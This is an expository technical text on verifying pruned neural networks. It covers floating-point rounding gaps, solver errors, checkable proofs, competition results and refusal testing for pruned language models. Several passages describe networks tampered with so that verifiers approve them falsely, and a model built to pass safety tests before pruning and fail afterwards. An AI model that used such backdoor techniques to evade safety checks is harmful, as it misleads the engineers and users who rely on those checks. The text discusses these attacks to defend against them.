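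When the network runs on someone else's computer, the user may not know which computation took place. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol that accepts a result if each operation is within an error tolerance. If two parties disagree, the protocol traces the dispute to a single operation that someone can check. This establishes that the provider ran the agreed network, but not that the network is safe.

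### Rounding on the device

The solver reasons about real numbers, but most devices compute in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. In the pruned network, the output is never below −0.5 in exact arithmetic, so a solver can prove $y \ge -0.5$. Now take the input

$$x_1 = 0.5 + 3 \cdot 2^{-24}, \qquad x_2 = 0$$

which 32-bit floating point represents exactly. The sum in $h_2$ should be $1 + 3 \cdot 2^{-24}$. This lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rounding rule moves it up to $1 + 4 \cdot 2^{-24}$. The device therefore computes

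$$y = (0.5 + 3 \cdot 2^{-24}) - (1 + 4 \cdot 2^{-24}) = -0.5 - 2^{-24}$$

and the proved property fails, by about 0.00000006.

A margin larger than the rounding error solves the problem. The device performs three additions or subtractions that can round, and each changes its result by at most $2^{-24}$, so the computed output is within about 0.0000002 of the exact one. The property $y \le 1.6$ holds with a margin of 1.1, so it also holds on the device. This is the margin rule for comparing an original network with a pruned one, applied here to the exact network and the rounded one.

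For larger networks, the difficulty is finding a bound on rounding error that is both valid and small. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) derives such a bound for a fast robustness check, which computes a number $L$ that limits how quickly one class's lead over another can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is more than $L\varepsilon$, no input within distance $\varepsilon$ can reverse it. $L$ usually overstates the network's real sensitivity, so the excess might absorb any rounding error.

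A certificate proved in exact arithmetic can be false for the network as it runs, because computers round. Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers in the first experiment, though only at distances between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which are far too small to matter. With 16-bit arithmetic, which small devices often use, the distances rose to between about 0.0004 and 0.009. At the distances normally used for these classifiers, a search over ordinary images found no false certificates. But when Murray manipulated the weights to amplify rounding, the same search found that 24 of 9,549 certificates were false on MNIST and 370, or 7.9%, on CIFAR-10. The certifier could not detect the manipulation, because the manipulated and ordinary networks behave almost identically in exact arithmetic.

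Murray fixes this by bounding the rounding error over the whole region around the input and requiring the lead to exceed $L\varepsilon$ by at least as much as rounding could reduce it. This certifies somewhat fewer inputs. The drop was small on every model except the CIFAR-10 one, where measurements made before deployment recovered most of the lost certifications.

The order of additions matters as well, and pruning can change it. Suppose a device keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, a pruned term, 0.4 and 0.4. A program for dense matrices might add the terms in pairs:

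$$(100 + 0) + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 \to 101$$

A program for sparse matrices stores only the three nonzero terms and might add them from left to right. It rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and again rounds to 100. The results differ even though the weights and the input are the same. *TAO* lists other causes of variation in deployed systems, including merging several operations into one and scheduling parallel work differently. The same device can therefore give slightly different outputs on two runs.

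Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that current verifiers do not account for differences between the exact network and the deployed one. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed network could produce. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and each of the eight verifiers they tried wrongly approved at least some of them. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not have helped, because the exact networks were safe. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the discrepancy between the exact and deployed networks the implementation gap.

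These networks were built to deceive, so the result does not mean that ordinary pruned networks often fail this way. It matters most when the engineer did not train the network and must consider that someone may have tampered with it.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is sound for a device that always adds in the same order, if the verifier follows that order and uses the device's precision and rounding rules, but they do not offer a finished solution. The engineer would have to finalize the sparse matrix program before verification and not change it afterwards. Fixed-point arithmetic, which many small processors support, is another option because its rounding error is easier to bound.

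One can also verify the network's program code directly, including its floating-point operations, but current tools for this are weak. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested several general-purpose program verifiers on 912 tasks each. In its basic configuration, ESBMC solved 162 correctly and gave no wrong answers, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC solved 371 and gave 121 wrong answers.

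### Wrong answers from the solver

An UNSAT answer may also be a mistake. Competition results are a limited guide to how often this happens, because the organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. Under the rules of VNN-COMP 2026, a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150 and an unknown earns nothing. But the organizers can normally show that an UNSAT answer is wrong only if some tool produces a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so all 200 answers counted as correct. ACT may be better at this task, or it may have an undetected bug.

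Some tools return UNSAT without a proof. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and optimization, and reports UNSAT if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet SobolBox received credit for 204 of them. An engineer therefore has to know how a tool reaches its answer before treating UNSAT as a proof.

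Before 2026, the organizers accepted counterexamples that violated the property only within a small numerical tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and a fixed version of a standard program computes the output. A violation that depends on an output tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points but no longer counts against a tool that answered UNSAT.

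The most direct remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli et al., 2025) describes how such proofs work. The proof contains the search tree, so the checker can confirm that each branching point covers both phases of a neuron. Each leaf contains the weights from Farkas' lemma that combine its constraints into a contradiction, so the checker only has to compute the weighted sum.

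For $y \le 1.6$ on the pruned small network, the tree has a single leaf. Along the way, the verifier records two facts, called lemmas: $h_1$ is always active because $z_1 \ge 0$, and $h_2$ is always active because $z_2 \ge 0.5$. The contradiction is then

$$y = h_1 - h_2 \;\le\; z_1 - z_2 = x_2 - 0.5 \;\le\; 0.5$$

which is incompatible with $y > 1.6$. The step from $h_1$ to $z_1$ uses the lemma about $h_1$. The step from $h_2$ to $z_2$ needs no lemma, because a ReLU's output is never below its input. The lemma about $h_2$ is therefore true but unnecessary, and the proof is shorter without it.

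When checking a real network, the verifier may record many lemmas that the final contradictions don't depend on, making the proofs too large to store or check conveniently. Isac and colleagues work backwards from each leaf, keep the lemmas that its contradiction depends on directly or indirectly, and delete the rest. They also look for ways to reach the same conclusions from fewer lemmas. Their best version made proofs 37–82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30–88%, but verification took 7–20% longer.

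Most earlier proofs used formats specific to one verifier. PICID, which derives unsat cores from its proofs, writes them in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. Carcara, an existing checker that uses exact arithmetic, can then check them. Isac and colleagues report that over 99% of PICID's proofs passed. PICID wrongly answered UNSAT to one query, and the proof mechanism identified the steps that might have caused the error.

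Checkable proofs reduce the amount of software that an engineer has to trust, because once a proof has been checked, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the solver. This is becoming more useful as AI systems write more of the verifiers. Vibecheck's developers, for example, produced it in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, and it came second in VNN-COMP 2026 with 3,108 questions solved and no recorded errors.

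The checker starts from the formula, so it cannot detect whether the formula describes the wrong network. PICID's proofs also leave out preprocessing, the stage that turns the network and the property into equations. If that stage encoded the pruned weights incorrectly, the proof could still pass every check. The device running the network may also round its results, even though the checker uses exact arithmetic.

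### Questions without an answer

One VNN-COMP benchmark has 60 hard robustness questions about networks trained for provable robustness. The winning solver proved 27 properties, refuted 11 and left 22 unanswered. The share of true properties is therefore between 45%, if all the unanswered ones are false, and 82%, if they are all true. Excluding the unanswered questions gives 27 of 38, or 71%, but this is a poor estimate because the questions a solver cannot finish are not a random sample.

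A report on a pruned network should give all three counts. For deployment, an unknown result on a required property means the requirement has not been met. The engineer can allow more time, split the input region, or try another tool. A weaker property may also be enough, as in the road sign example. If none of this works, the engineer has learned that the network is hard to verify but has no counterexample for repairing it.

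### How large a network a verifier can handle

The MUC-G4 experiments tested pruned networks with up to 200 hidden neurons, fewer than the 300 in an ACAS Xu network. The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 standard questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The table gives the winner's results on these networks and several others from the competition.

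| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarized traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
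| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet the winner proved all of its properties. Some of those properties let only one pixel vary, which leaves most of the network's phases fixed. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations harder to approximate than a ReLU, and the winner left 77 questions about them unresolved. The percentages also depend on how the benchmark teams chose the questions. For example, the α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark and left out images that a simple method could verify.

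Another benchmark shows that two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but some of its stable neurons become unstable, which makes the same property harder to prove. For a pruned network too, the number of unstable neurons is a better guide to the difficulty of verification than the number of weights.

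Simpler checks can handle larger networks. Murray notes that recent work applies certification based on the constant $L$ to networks with billions of parameters. This check only compares a lead with a limit, so it needs no search over phases. However, it fails to certify many robust inputs, and it covers only robustness.

### Pruned language models

Engineers also prune large language models, whose most important safety requirements cannot be verified. A formula requiring a model to refuse harmful requests would need a condition $P$ that picks out every harmful request, in any wording or language, and a condition $Q$ that picks out refusals. Nobody knows how to write either as constraints on numbers. The model also generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, feeding each token back in as input, so a single question involves hundreds of runs of the network.

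Researchers can prove more limited statements. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next token when its internal representation of the text changes slightly. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. Raising this factor from 1.5 to 2 removed the wrong results that sampling had exposed, but lowered the share of texts certified at one size of change from 54% to 40%. Since the evidence for the factor comes from samples, the result is closer to a well-tested estimate than to an UNSAT proof. Keeping the next token unchanged is also a much narrower property than refusing a request.

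Verification tools can also verify a small filter that screens requests before they reach a language model. The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 uses two such classifiers, one that recognizes questions about whether the chatbot is human and one that recognizes medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies. For each sentence, the benchmark includes the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of generated rewordings, and the tool must determine whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box. The winning tool answered all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

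These proofs cover boxes in the space of sentence embeddings, the numbers a language model produces for the classifier. A new rewording with the same meaning may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence. A verifier can recheck a pruned classifier on the same boxes, but pruning the language model may change every sentence's embedding, so the boxes have to be redrawn before any proof about the classifier is relevant.

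Testing is the only option for the language model itself, and the usual measures of a pruned model's quality are not enough. A pruned model could keep its perplexity on ordinary text while refusing fewer harmful requests. Wanda scores weights using activations from a set of sample texts. If those texts contain no harmful requests, the criterion does nothing specific to protect the weights that refusals depend on.

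A useful test is to give the original and the pruned model the same requests and compare their answers one by one, because similar totals can hide changes in individual answers. For example, if the original refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests and the pruned model refuses 988, the pruned model might be answering twelve requests that the original refused and refusing the ten that the original answered. The test should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a damaged model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

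The strength of the conclusion depends on how the tester chose the requests. If a pruned model answers none of 1,000 randomly drawn harmful requests, the tester can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than about 0.3% of requests from the same source. A service that receives a million such requests a day could still answer up to 3,000 of them. The figure also doesn't apply to people who deliberately search for wording that gets the model to answer, since their requests are not random draws. An UNSAT result doesn't have this weakness because it covers every input in the region.

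Tests on the original model cannot replace tests on the pruned one. Pruning may weaken refusals by accident, and someone can deliberately build a model that passes safety tests before pruning and fails them afterwards. Testers therefore have to use the pruning pattern, weights and number format that users will receive, and repeat the tests whenever any of these changes.
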